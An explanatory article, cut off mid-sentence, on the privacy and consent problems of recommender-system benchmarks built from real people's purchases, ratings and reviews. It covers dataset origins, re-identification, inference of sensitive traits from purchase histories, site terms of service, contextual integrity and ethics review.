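# Privacy and Consent When Recommender Benchmarks Use Real People's Purchases, Ratings and Reviews

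## How purchase and rating histories became benchmark data

A recommender system is software that uses the past behaviour of a person and others to predict which items that person will like or buy. Online shops, film services and review sites use such systems to choose what each visitor sees first. Most researchers who invent new methods compare them using benchmark datasets, which are fixed, shared collections of data for scoring competing methods. Many of the best-known datasets contain what real people bought, rated or wrote on ordinary websites. Their basic unit is the interaction history, the dated list of items one user bought, rated, reviewed or viewed.

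A company can test a recommender on live customers, and a laboratory can test one on recruited volunteers. Offline evaluation, which uses old records, needs neither, and anyone with the same file can repeat the experiment. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) give these as the main reasons offline evaluation dominates, and cite an earlier count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on it. They also caution that a method that predicts old behaviour well may still do badly with live users.

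### Scoring a method on a hidden purchase

The usual test of a recommender hides the end of each history. Suppose an invented shopper bought a tent, a sleeping bag, a camping stove, a headlamp and a water filter, in that order. The experimenter reserves the water filter for the final test and the headlamp for tuning the recommender's settings, then trains the recommender on the first three purchases and everyone else's histories. In the final test, the recommender receives the shopper's first four purchases and ranks the other products in the shop by how likely each is to come next. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes this split for Amazon reviews, where the products each person reviewed stand in for purchases.

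Two common scores are Recall@10 and NDCG@10. Recall@10 is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten. NDCG@10 also gives more credit for a higher rank. An item at rank *r* scores 1/log₂(*r* + 1), or zero if it is below tenth place. If the water filter ranks third, the shopper counts as a success for Recall@10 and scores 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5 for NDCG@10. If it ranks twelfth, the shopper scores zero on both. The experimenter then averages each score over all users.

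Real scores are low. When Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran seven published methods on Amazon's beauty products, the best one put the hidden product in the top ten for 7.2% of users (*An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*).

The example also shows why researchers need long purchase histories linked to individual shoppers. Without the code that ties the five purchases to one shopper, they would be five unrelated sales, and researchers would have nothing from which to predict the water filter. A shopper with only two purchases is of little more use, because one is used for testing and the other for tuning, which leaves none for training. Researchers therefore discard short histories, often those with fewer than five items, and the people who remain in the benchmark are those with longer records. This can remove most users.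 *On the Efficiency of Sequentially Aware Recommender Systems* (2026) kept only users with 5 to 200 interactions, which reduced Amazon's beauty data from 1,210,271 users to 52,361, about 4% of the original.

It is less clear whether the tests need such long histories. Han and colleagues built a simple rule that uses only a user's last one or two items, finds products that other people chose soon after those items, and ranks them mainly by how similar their descriptions are. The rule requires no training, yet it beat all seven methods on four Amazon categories. They also took SASRec, a standard model that uses a whole history, and gave it only the previous item. Its Recall@10 on beauty products fell from 6.21% to 5.98%. The full history helped much more on MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, and on a set of news clicks. These scores suggest that short linked fragments might do nearly as well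 as complete histories for some of the most popular Amazon tests, but Han and colleagues did not test a dataset published in that form.

Dates matter too, because they determine the order of the items. Some researchers also split every history at the same date, so that no method trains on events later than the ones it has to predict.

### Companies, research sites and crawlers

The most famous company release is the Netflix Prize dataset. In October 2006 Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given to 17,770 films, with a number replacing each subscriber's name. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict a further set of ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, and a team won in 2009. Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses, also released data for a challenge, and Mancino and colleagues' survey lists that dataset among the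 most used in the field. Companies keep other data private, and 17.7% of the datasets in the survey were proprietary.

Other researchers run their own service. *Wavelet Enhanced Adaptive Frequency Filter for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) describes MovieLens as a noncommercial film recommendation website. Its users rate films to get suggestions, and the ratings become research data. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that MovieLens-1M holds 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined in 2000, and that a later version holds ten million ratings.

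The largest collections come from crawling, in which a program visits public web pages and copies their contents. Julian McAuley's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, is a prominent source. The lab's *Recommender Systems Datasets* describes the 2014 Amazon collection as "a large crawl of product reviews". McAuley lists dozens more in *Recommender Systems and Personalization Datasets*, including reviews of businesses on Google Maps (the Google Local datasets) and reading records from Goodreads, a book review site. Crawling can also record people who wrote nothing. Researchers built one dataset of 15.5 million users by recording everyone connected to the chats of Twitch, a live-streaming site, every ten minutes for 43 days.

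The crawled Amazon review datasets have grown quickly. McAuley's *Amazon product data*, released in 2014, contains 142.8 million reviews. Ni's *Amazon Review Data (2018)* contains 233.1 million, up to October 2018. The current version, from McAuley Lab, has 571.54 million reviews by 54.51 million users and runs to September 2023. The 2014 total is also given as 82.83 million, which counts only unique reviews. McAuley explains that the raw file contains duplicates because Amazon shows the same reviews under near-identical products, such as the VHS and DVD of one film.

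| Dataset | Route | People | Records | Records per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Company release | 480,189 | 100.5 million ratings | 209 |
| MovieLens-1M | Researchers' own service | 6,040 | 1.0 million ratings | 166 |
| MovieLens-10M | Researchers' own service | 71,567 | 10.0 million ratings | 140 |
| Goodreads | Crawl | 808,749 | 225.4 million interactions | 279 |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | Crawl | 54.5 million | 571.5 million reviews | 10 |
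| Google Local 2021 | Crawl | 113.6 million | 666.3 million reviews | 6 |

The last column is an average, so it doesn't show that many people wrote only one or two reviews. Ni found that only 75.26 million of the 233.1 million reviews in the 2018 Amazon release remain when every user and every product must have at least five.

Mancino and colleagues classified datasets by who created and released them, and attributed 59.5% to universities and research institutions and 27.5% to companies. These shares are a poor guide to where the behaviour took place, because a university laboratory's crawl of a shop's reviews counts as academic data even though the reviewers were dealing with the shop. A few datasets begin with the person's agreement, such as the Amazon purchase histories used in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which customers chose to share with researchers.

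### How much of the field depends on them

*Green Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that in 2013, MovieLens data appeared in 31% of the papers at ACM RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, and Netflix data in 9%. By 2023, the 2018 Amazon collection was the most common, at 32%, followed by MovieLens at 28%. In *APS Explorer*, Vente, Heep and colleagues (2025) examined all 58 full papers from the 2024 conference and found Amazon data in 38%, some version of MovieLens in 34% and Yelp in 15%.

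The most used file is probably still MovieLens-1M. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, found it in 17.2% of the papers at RecSys 2024 and in 22% of those at SIGIR 2024, a large conference on search and information retrieval. These shares are lower than the 34% above partly because they cover one version of MovieLens, not the whole family. Surveys with other samples found higher shares. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) cites earlier reviews that found MovieLens in 40% to 84% of papers and Amazon data in 35% to 42%.

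The nearest figure for 2025 and 2026 covers only papers on generative recommendation, in which a model produces the next item's identifier much as a language model produces the next word. Han and colleagues collected 94 of these papers from 2022 to 2026, roughly two thirds of them from 2025 or 2026. About 87% of the 94 used Amazon reviews. This share doesn't represent the whole field, because generative methods use titles, descriptions and other text, which the Amazon files have in abundance and many rating datasets lack.

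Researchers seldom explain why they chose a dataset. Vente and colleagues found that 50 of the 58 papers at RecSys 2024 gave no reason why their data suited the experiment, and 29 said only that the datasets were "real-world", so a large part of the data's appeal is that it is real. Old records also stay in use for a long time. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* runs its tests on Amazon reviews that people posted between May 1996 and July 2014, so a toy review from 2005 can still be a test item in 2026.

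### Reviews as test material for language models

Older recommenders could often work with only four facts per record: the user, the item, the star rating and the time. Ni offers the 2018 Amazon data in that form as a 6.7-gigabyte file, while the full reviews take up 34 gigabytes. Language models have made the review text valuable too. McAuley Lab reports on its page for the 2023 release that the reviews total 30.14 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

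Researchers now use much of this text to test personalisation, meaning how well a model adapts its output to a particular person. LaMP, a 2023 benchmark, includes a task in which a model receives someone's earlier Amazon reviews and the text of a new one, and has to predict the new review's star rating. One task in its 2024 successor, LongLaMP, is to write the review itself. As in the water filter example, the model has to predict a hidden part of someone's history, but that part may now be the person's opinion or way of writing.

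Recommender researchers now also test language models on people's reviews and ratings. In one experiment in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025), the model received ten reviews connected with the user and ten connected with the item, and was scored on how far its predicted rating was from the real one. *RecThinker* (2026) tests a language-model agent, which can use tools before it answers, on Amazon CD reviews and MovieLens-1M, with only 100 users in each test set.

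Reviews can also supply a benchmark's reference answers. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) used a language model to break Amazon reviews from the 2014 collection into short statements and assemble them into reference explanations, against which other models' explanations could be checked. In the toys category, 163,711 interactions yielded 823,932 statements, about 42 per reviewer.

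Leaving user profiles out of a dataset does not stop a model from building them. Mancino and colleagues note that datasets rarely include rich descriptions of their users, because of privacy constraints, and that recommendation models commonly construct these descriptions from the interaction history instead, for example by combining a person's reviews.

### Codes in place of names

Pseudonymised and anonymised data differ in how far they have been separated from the people in them. Pseudonymised data have codes in place of names, but each person's records stay linked. If the camping shopper becomes "user 0417" and the five dated purchases remain under that code, the history is pseudonymised. Data are anonymised when nobody could identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used. A table showing only that 40,000 customers bought a tent last year would normally qualify.

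Re-identification means working out which real person a pseudonymised record belongs to. Suppose a colleague remembers roughly when the shopper bought the tent and the stove. If only one history in the file has both items around those dates, the colleague knows the shopper is user 0417 and can read the other three purchases. Two researchers re-identified subscribers in the Netflix data in a similar way, using film ratings on a public website.

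Dataset descriptions often use these words loosely. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* calls the MovieLens-1M ratings "anonymous", and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* calls its donated Amazon purchases "anonymized". Both datasets keep each person's records together, so they are pseudonymised. Whether they are also anonymised depends on what an outsider could find out, not just on whether names are missing. Some releases even include names. Ni's list of fields for the 2018 Amazon data, for example, has one for the reviewer's name. Publishing only totals, such as the number of people who bought a tent, would avoid most of these problems, but totals contain no individual histories, so there would be no last purchase to hide from the recommender.

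## What a published record reveals about a person

A dataset can leave out names and still describe people closely through its other fields. The table compares five datasets that recommender researchers use.

| Dataset | How it marks the person | Time of each entry | What else it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon 2014 | Code and display name | Day | Rating, review text |
| Amazon 2023 | Code | Second or finer | Rating, review text, photos, verified-purchase flag |
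| Google Local 2021 | Account number and name | Finer than a second | Rating, review text, photos, the business and its reply |
| Goodreads | Code that looks like a hash | Second | Books added, started and finished, ratings |
| MovieLens-1M | Number from 1 to 6,040 | Second | Ratings, gender, age band, occupation, ZIP code |

### Field by field

In the 2014 Amazon data, McAuley Lab lists a display name next to each reviewer's code, along with the star rating, full text and date of each review. Reviewers choose their display names, so some are nicknames and others are real names. Anyone who recognises a name in the file can use the code beside it to find everything else that person reviewed.

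The 2023 release has no field for a display name. Its documentation, McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews 2023*, lists a reviewer code, any photos the reviewer posted, a flag for verified purchases, and a time precise to the second or finer. Exact times can reveal more about a person's habits than dates alone. For example, a reviewer who often posts at four in the morning may work nights or have a newborn.

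*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) counts all the beauty reviews under one code as a single person's data. Each person also keeps the same code across product categories. McAuley Lab divides the reviews into 34 files, nearly all of them for one category each. The user counts of these files add up to about 241 million, but the collection has only 54.5 million users, so the average code appears in more than four files. One person's reviews of vitamins, nappies and novels may be in three separate files, and anyone can link them by the code. Some categories are sensitive, such as Health and Household, which has 25.6 million reviews by 12.5 million people.

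McAuley Lab describes the code only as the "ID of the reviewer" and does not say whether it is a new code or the identifier of the person's public Amazon profile. If it is the profile's identifier, leaving out the display name protects the person very little. Otherwise, an outsider would have to identify the person from the reviews themselves.

Google Local 2021 lists the reviewer's name and account number with each dated review. Each review also links to a record of the business, where McAuley includes its address, coordinates and type. A named person's reviews therefore form a partial list of places they have probably visited, which might include a dentist, a bar and a place of worship. The timestamp on each review shows when the person posted it, not when they visited. The dataset also includes replies from businesses, and a clinic's reply can confirm that the reviewer was a patient.

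The user codes in the Goodreads data look like hashes, which are fixed-length strings that a formula computes from an original identifier. The codes still link each reader's records. Besides opinions, these records have fields for when the person added a book to a shelf, whether they read it, and when they started and finished. A book about leaving a violent partner discloses something about the person who saved it, even if they never rated it.

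MovieLens-1M describes the viewers directly, though it has no review text. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group that runs MovieLens, lists each user's gender, age band (out of seven), occupation code (out of 21) and ZIP code. The youngest band is "Under 18", and the occupations include school student and unemployed. Users supplied these details voluntarily, and GroupLens did not check them. It left out anyone who had supplied none. The file has been public since February 2003, according to GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003). GroupLens dropped all demographic information from the later ten-million-rating release, but researchers still use the older file.

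Some smaller datasets describe people's bodies. McAuley Lab offers records from 105,508 users of the clothing rental service RentTheRunway. The records can include weight, height, bust size, body type, age and the occasion for the rental. Researchers need the measurements to predict whether a dress will fit, so they can't simply delete them.

### How a flag turns an opinion into a purchase record

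A review by itself shows only that someone commented on a product. The reviewer may have borrowed the product, received it as a present or never used it. The verified-purchase flag removes much of this doubt because it means Amazon has confirmed the purchase.

A hypothetical review of a home pregnancy test might complain only about a torn box. The text contains nothing personal, but together with the code, the time and the flag, it shows that the holder of a particular account bought the test before a time recorded to the second. It doesn't show who used the test.

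The flag covers only products that people chose to review, so the dataset is a sample of their shopping. The sample is probably not random, since people may avoid reviewing their most embarrassing purchases. But reviewers who held back for that reason were thinking of people reading a single product page, and may not have expected anyone to read all their reviews together.

### Facts about people who wrote nothing

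Reviewers often explain why they bought something, and the reason often involves another person. *Information Types in Product Reviews* (2025) found that people share much more personal information when they review toys and games. They buy these mostly for others, especially children, and say who the product was for and how it went. The sample record McAuley Lab displays for its 2014 Amazon data mentions the reviewer's spouse.

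Stax and Slokom (2022), in *Minimizing Mindless Mentions*, use "mindless mentions" to mean personal details that have nothing to do with a review's main message. They warn that such details build up over many reviews and could eventually identify the writer. For example, one review might mention a daughter, another her asthma and a third the town where she goes to school. Stax and Slokom argue that software should edit these details out.

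Some such details are necessary. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (2017) searched 915,446 Amazon reviews of baby products for signs of dangerous goods. Some of these reviews describe injuries to the reviewer's own child. The injury is private information about a child who never consented, but it is also the most useful part of the review for other parents and safety regulators.

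Records of health products can also reveal information about adults other than the buyer. A carer who reviews a walking frame may name the illness of the parent who uses it. A purchase can concern someone else even without a review. The EU's Court of Justice has treated online medicine orders as health data, including when the buyer may be ordering for another person.

### Inferring traits from ratings

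A record can also reveal traits that nobody mentioned. In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed this for gender using only film ratings. They represented each MovieLens-1M user as a row of ratings, one per film, with a zero for every film the user hadn't rated. They then trained simple classifiers on users whose gender they knew and tested the classifiers on the rest.

Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlurM(or)e*, later repeated the experiment. They report that the original logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, was 80.2% accurate. That is only about 8 points better than always guessing "male", which would be right 72% of the time because 4,331 of the 6,040 users are men. Their own version reached 76%, or 81% after they rescaled the ratings.

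AUC is a fairer measure when groups differ greatly in size. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The original logistic regression had an AUC of 0.85. Another classifier used only which films each person had rated, without the star ratings, and still reached 0.81. Most of the information about gender therefore came from people's choice of films, so hiding the stars would protect users very little.

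Inferring gender adds nothing to MovieLens-1M, which already lists it for every user, but it puts people in other datasets at risk. In principle, someone could train a classifier on MovieLens-1M and apply it to the ten-million-rating release, from which GroupLens removed gender. Weinsberg and colleagues found that a recommender can infer users' gender if a relatively small number of other users disclose theirs, so the privacy of those who withhold it depends partly on what strangers disclose. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) showed how a recommender could choose which items to ask people to rate so that their answers would expose private attributes.

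### Inferring traits from purchases

Purchases reveal more kinds of things about a person than films do. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, studied 4,248 Amazon customers who had shared their purchase histories and answered a survey. The researchers recorded only whether each customer had ever bought anything in each of 1,619 product categories, not how often. They trained a separate model for each trait on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest.

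The AUC for predicting traits from purchases was about 0.9 for gender, 0.87 for being 55 or older, 0.81 for being Black and 0.73 for smoking cigarettes. Customers who bought a container for used needles had more than seven times the odds of having diabetes, and those who bought rolling papers had more than thirty times the odds of using marijuana. Other links were less obvious. Customers who bought pickles, for example, were more likely to be white and less likely to be Black. A random 15% of the product categories was enough to predict gender with an AUC above 0.8.

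Diabetes was much harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.61. One reason may be that the survey asked whether anyone in the household had it, so the label often described someone other than the buyer. For customers who lived alone and shared their account with nobody, the AUC rose to 0.82. This higher figure is uncertain, because only 61 of these customers reported diabetes and the test used about a fifth of the sample, so it is probably based on about a dozen people with the condition.

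Berke and colleagues had to train their models on labelled examples, but a language model can guess from a shopping list without such training. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, gave five language models the purchases of 3,449 people from the same data and asked for each buyer's gender. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.67 and 0.70. The models relied on stereotypes. All five linked vehicle lift kits and DVD players with men, although women in the data bought them more often. Telling the models not to use stereotypes lowered the scores by only about 0.008 on average.

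Newer work suggests the models have improved. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, report an F1 score of 0.81 for gender on the same data with Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model. They got this result even though they kept shared accounts, which Luca and colleagues had excluded. The model's guesses at age were off by 8.2 years on average. The researchers also had it estimate the probability of ten more sensitive traits and events. The table compares the main results with those of Berke and colleagues.

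| Trait or event | Trained classifier, AUC (Berke and colleagues) | Language model, AUC (Mitsuhashi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant | not tested | 0.82 |
| Had a child | not tested | 0.79 |
| Uses a wheelchair | not tested | 0.72 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Marijuana | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Alcohol | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Cigarettes | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Lost a job | not tested | 0.50 |
| Divorced | not tested | 0.49 |

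The two columns come from different selections of customers, so small differences mean little. But the gap for cigarettes is large, and the simple classifier did better. A classifier trained on a modest set of labelled histories can therefore be a bigger threat to privacy than a language model. The results also vary by what a trait makes people buy. A new baby requires a lot of shopping, while losing a job doesn't lead people to buy any particular product.

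These scores don't apply directly to the Amazon review datasets. The typical customer in Berke and colleagues' study had made 291 purchases, while the average reviewer in the 2023 release wrote about ten reviews. Benchmarks favour longer histories, but even these usually cover a small part of a person's shopping. However, reviews also contain text, and a reviewer who writes "as a diabetic" discloses a condition that would otherwise have to be inferred.

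Cost is no longer a barrier to inferring personal traits from purchase histories. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that having a language model read one customer's history costs between a tenth of a cent and one cent. Their own system is cheaper because it works out what each common purchase or combination of purchases suggests about a buyer, then looks up the answer for everyone who made them. With this method, the AUC for predicting pregnancy fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. A major Japanese bank already uses a version of the system for marketing, applying it to payments by tens of millions of customers. The designers left out sexual orientation on ethical grounds, but nothing technical prevents another team from including it.

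The system can also draw conclusions about people who are not in the data. It inferred from a baby-registry purchase that a close friend or relative of the buyer had recently had a child.

The evidence on politics is more indirect. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) had a language model infer six traits from the advertisements people had seen online, and the model did better than chance on party preference, gender, education and employment. Advertisements are not purchases, but they partly reflect what companies know about a person's shopping. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) inferred traits such as age, income and occupation from ordinary online posts, with success rates of about 85% to 87% on two benchmarks. Product reviews are usually narrower than posts, so a similar test on reviews might well give lower figures.

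### Fairness tests and guessed genders

Some researchers infer users' gender because they need it to find out whether a recommender treats women and men differently. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) describes studies that group MovieLens users by gender, age and occupation, fields that also make those users easier to recognise.

A simple test shows why the labels are necessary. Suppose a site recommends jobs. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describe a standard called statistical parity, which in this case would require

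P(recommended | woman) = P(recommended | man).

If a job site shows a well-paid engineering job to 12% of men and 4% of women, it fails a fairness test that compares those percentages. Nobody can calculate them without knowing which users are women. Vassøy and Langseth explain that withholding gender from the recommender doesn't make it fair, because other data carry the same information. For example, the BlurMe result shows that a system that never receives anyone's gender can still infer it from the films they rate.

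Most shopping and review datasets have no gender field, so some researchers infer gender themselves. *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation* (2019) used Yelp data that included users' names but no demographic details. The researchers put the names through an online tool that returns a probable gender and used the results to test recommenders for bias. They also published the prepared dataset, which linked these guesses about gender to people's ratings of restaurants and shops and their lists of friends.

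*The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020) similarly used software to label the gender of Amazon reviewers from the first word of each display name. The labels agreed well with human judgements, and the paper describes them as the gender that a name signals to readers. That is the right measure for studying how readers react to women's and men's reviews, but in a test of whether a recommender serves women worse, it is only a substitute for the person's own answer, and errors in the labels can hide a real difference or distort its size.

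Removing gender from a file protects people's privacy a little, but it makes discrimination harder to detect. Researchers then guess the missing labels, which brings back much of the exposure and adds mistakes. Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021) altered user profiles to hide gender and found that the recommendations could remain fair and become more diverse. But someone still needs the true labels to check such a result. It would probably be better to ask people for their gender, tell them what the question is for, and keep their answers in a restricted file that only the fairness testers can use.

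### An invented history of eight items

A hypothetical user, 5520, has eight reviews in a dataset with the same fields as Amazon Reviews 2023. All eight are flagged as verified purchases.

| Date of review | Item | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Women's running shoes | The reviewer is probably a woman who runs, unless the shoes were for someone else |
| 2 March | Prenatal vitamins | Someone is pregnant or hopes to be, and the shoes make the reviewer the likeliest person |
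| 18 April | Container for used needles | Someone injects medicine at home, perhaps for diabetes |
| 30 May | Polish–English picture book | The family may speak Polish |
| 11 September | Newborn nappies | A baby has probably arrived, which gives a rough date of birth |
| 4 November | Bed rail for an adult | The text mentions her father's stroke |
| 15 January | Local history of a small town | She may live there or have relatives there |
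| 6 February | Guide to divorce | Her marriage may be in trouble, or a friend's |

Several of these guesses could be wrong, and later purchases change how likely the earlier guesses are. The vitamins alone could have been for a sister. After the nappies, a pregnancy in the household is the simplest explanation for both purchases, and diabetes during pregnancy becomes one of several possible explanations for the needles.

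Mitsuhashi and colleagues' language model could not detect divorce better than chance, but that result is an average over people who mostly bought nothing relevant. It does not rule out detecting divorce among the few who bought a divorce guide.

Readers don't have to infer anything from the bed rail review, because the reviewer wrote down what had happened to her father. He has no code of his own in the dataset, so even if he learned that the dataset existed, he could find the review only if he knew which reviewer was his daughter.

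## Whether reviewers agreed to research use

The invented shopper who reviewed a bed rail wanted other buyers to read her opinion, but that does not mean she agreed to let a laboratory copy it, link it to her seven other reviews and publish them all as test data. Discussions of reviewers' consent often fail to distinguish between posting in public, accepting a site's terms, consenting to a study and not objecting.

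Someone who posts a public review knows that strangers will read it and can decide what to leave out. Accepting the site's terms is a contract with the company, which most people make once, when they open an account, and which covers everything they write afterwards. Consent to a study requires more than either of these, because researchers have to explain what they want to do and what the risks are, and the person can refuse or withdraw. Not objecting suggests approval only if people know about the use and have an easy way to stop it. Most reviewers have probably never heard of benchmark datasets, so their silence is poor evidence that they approve.

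The shopper's father, whose stroke she mentioned, did none of these things. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), customers agree "on behalf of yourself and all members of your household", but she can't consent to research for another adult by opening a shopping account, even if he lives with her.

A few recommender datasets do come from study participants who gave consent. The University of Waterloo's *ML-32M-Extension README Copy* (2025) describes an addition to a MovieLens dataset for which 51 participants gave "broad consent" to the storage and future unspecified use of their data. The university therefore gives the file only to researchers who study recommender evaluation or a similar topic.

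### What the sites' terms allow

The terms of all three review sites give the company very broad rights over what people post and give outsiders very few.

| Site | Date of terms | What the company may do with a review | What outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30 May 2025 | Use, change and distribute it for ever, with the reviewer's name, and pass these rights on | Personal, non-commercial use, without data mining or robots |
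| Goodreads | 28 April 2021 | Use, change and distribute it for ever, and pass these rights on | Personal, non-commercial use, without collecting reviews, data mining or robots |
| Yelp | 1 October 2025 | Use it for any purpose, and pass these rights on | Only what Yelp has expressly authorised |

Neither Amazon's terms nor those that Goodreads filed with California's Attorney General mention research. The Yelp wording comes from *Broad License Grant to Yelp for User Content*, a record by the tracker ConductAtlas, which counts clauses of this type on 249 of 343 platforms. Yelp also reserves the right to train AI models on reviews and to let others do the same, according to a passage from its terms that ThePainofTOS copied in *Your content can be distributed through any media*.

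Companies use their power to share reviews with other businesses. Book Riot's *Your Goodreads Reviews Don't Just Stay on Goodreads* found that Goodreads offered its members' reviews to booksellers, including Kobo and Powell's, in return for links back to the site. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT will show Yelp's reviews, ratings and photos in its answers, under a deal whose price the companies did not disclose.

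Yelp has also deliberately shared reviews with researchers. It began its dataset challenge for students in about 2012. Yelp (2015) kept the prizes for students but let other people use the data for academic purposes. *Yelp Open Dataset and Dataset Challenge Round 10* (Elmalem, 2017) then announced an open dataset, after teachers had used the challenge data in database classes and students had used it to learn machine learning. A contract covers each step, since the reviewer licenses the review to Yelp and Yelp licenses it to the researcher, although few reviewers probably expected their reviews to be used in a database class.

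The Amazon and Goodreads collections lack a clear chain of permission from reviewer to researcher. Reviewers give Amazon rights that it could pass to a university. But McAuley's laboratory obtained the 2014 Amazon reviews by crawling, and Amazon's current licence for visitors excludes "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Unless Amazon gave permission separately, a researcher can't argue that reviewers allowed the copying by accepting the terms. This doesn't prove that the copying wronged the reviewers, because a ban on robots protects the company's business at least as much as its customers, and the company can choose not to enforce it.

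People wrote the reviews in the Amazon datasets between 1996 and 2023, before the current terms, and researchers had published the Goodreads data by 2018. Evan's *This service provides archives of their terms of service* lists earlier Goodreads revisions in 2008, 2010 and December 2017. Goodreads treats continued use of the site as acceptance of each new version, so someone who left in 2012 never accepted the later ones. The table shows what the companies claim now, but some reviewers may have accepted different terms.

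The researchers who run MovieLens tell visitors on its home page that using the site helps GroupLens develop experimental tools, so MovieLens users came closer to consenting to research than Amazon reviewers did. But they may not have expected their ratings to leave the lab, let alone go to film marketers. The University of Minnesota offers the ratings to companies under a negotiated licence and advertises that they contain no identifying information about individuals. This overstates the anonymity of any version that includes ZIP codes, ages and occupations, as MovieLens-1M does.

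### The argument that public reviews are free to study

Reviewers write for strangers, and a researcher who reads their reviews sees nothing that a shopper couldn't. The risk also looks low, since most reviews concern products like blenders and novels, and the Amazon files have circulated for more than a decade without a well-known case of harm to a reviewer. Asking everyone for consent is hardly possible when the 2023 release covers 54.5 million people. Researchers would first have to identify them, which might intrude on them more than the benchmark does. The research can also benefit the public, for example when software finds reports of dangerous baby products.

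This is a good argument for much research on reviews, but it is weaker for linked histories. Researchers looking for dangerous cots need the text of cot reviews, but not the fact that one reviewer later bought a guide to divorce. Recommender research needs some links between purchases, though perhaps not always whole histories.

Researchers can also ask for volunteers, and thousands of Amazon customers have shared their purchase histories when asked. Defenders of crawled data can fairly answer that volunteers differ from other customers, and that a few thousand histories are too few to test a system that has to rank millions of products. Relying on consent therefore probably weakens the research, especially tests that need large amounts of data.

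The lack of known harm is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer whose employer or former partner found her in a dataset would probably never learn how.

In 2016, researchers in Denmark released data from the profiles of almost 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about sex and drugs, and told critics that the data were already public. The same defence would cover the Amazon release, so anyone who objects to the OkCupid release needs a further reason to accept the Amazon one, such as greater benefit or lower risk, since product reviews are usually much less sensitive.

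### Context, linked reviews and deletion

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004, partly because she thought sorting information into "public" and "private" missed what people care about. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Nissenbaum describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes. Described this way, the bed rail review looks quite different in the two settings.

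| | On the product page | In a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| About | The reviewer and her father | The reviewer and her father |
| Sender | The reviewer, through Amazon | A university laboratory |
| Receiver | People thinking of buying a bed rail | Anyone who downloads the file |
| Type of information | One opinion | Eight dated opinions and purchases |
| Terms | To help others choose, and she can edit or delete it | To score software, and she can't change it |

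A change in the flow of information counts against a new practice at first, but Nissenbaum allows that the practice can be better than the old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting and wider moral values. Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply that recommender systems, like reviews, exist to help people choose products. This argument is weaker if somebody uses the same file to build software that infers pregnancy.

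Linking is the most important change. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar problem in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record even though the public could find many such entries by searching courthouses one at a time. The justices accepted that collecting scattered public facts in one place can itself harm privacy.

Shopping and review sites do some of this linking themselves, which is the best answer to the objection. An Amazon or Goodreads profile page can show any visitor one person's reviews together. According to Goodreads' *Privacy Policy*, the company may also combine its data about a member with Amazon's. The objection is much weaker for people who knowingly keep an open profile. But a profile page shows one person at a time, and its owner can remove things from it. With a dataset, a program can search millions of people at once for everyone who reviewed,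 for example, both prenatal vitamins and a guide to divorce.

If the shopper deletes her review of the divorce guide, anyone who has already downloaded the dataset still has a copy and may go on using it for years. The sites' terms don't help her much, because the licences are irrevocable and Goodreads does not guarantee that members can remove everything they post. Goodreads did at least warn members, in its *Former Privacy Policy*, that anything they posted would become available to the public.

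Researchers can reply that nobody who publishes a letter can take back every copy, and that a benchmark has to stay fixed. If each laboratory's copy were missing different reviews, their scores could not be compared. This is a strong point, but compromises are possible. For years Twitter made researchers share tweet IDs instead of the text, so anyone who rebuilt a dataset later would not get the deleted tweets. This made it harder to repeat an old experiment exactly. A benchmark's publisher could reduce this problem by removing deleted reviews only when it releases a new numbered version, say once a year.

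### Why ethics boards seldom see these datasets

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with people, and many federal agencies apply it to research they conduct or fund. It requires an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to review much of this research. Some universities also apply the rule to research without federal funding. It usually doesn't cover research that a company funds itself.

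A human subject under the Common Rule is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses or studies it
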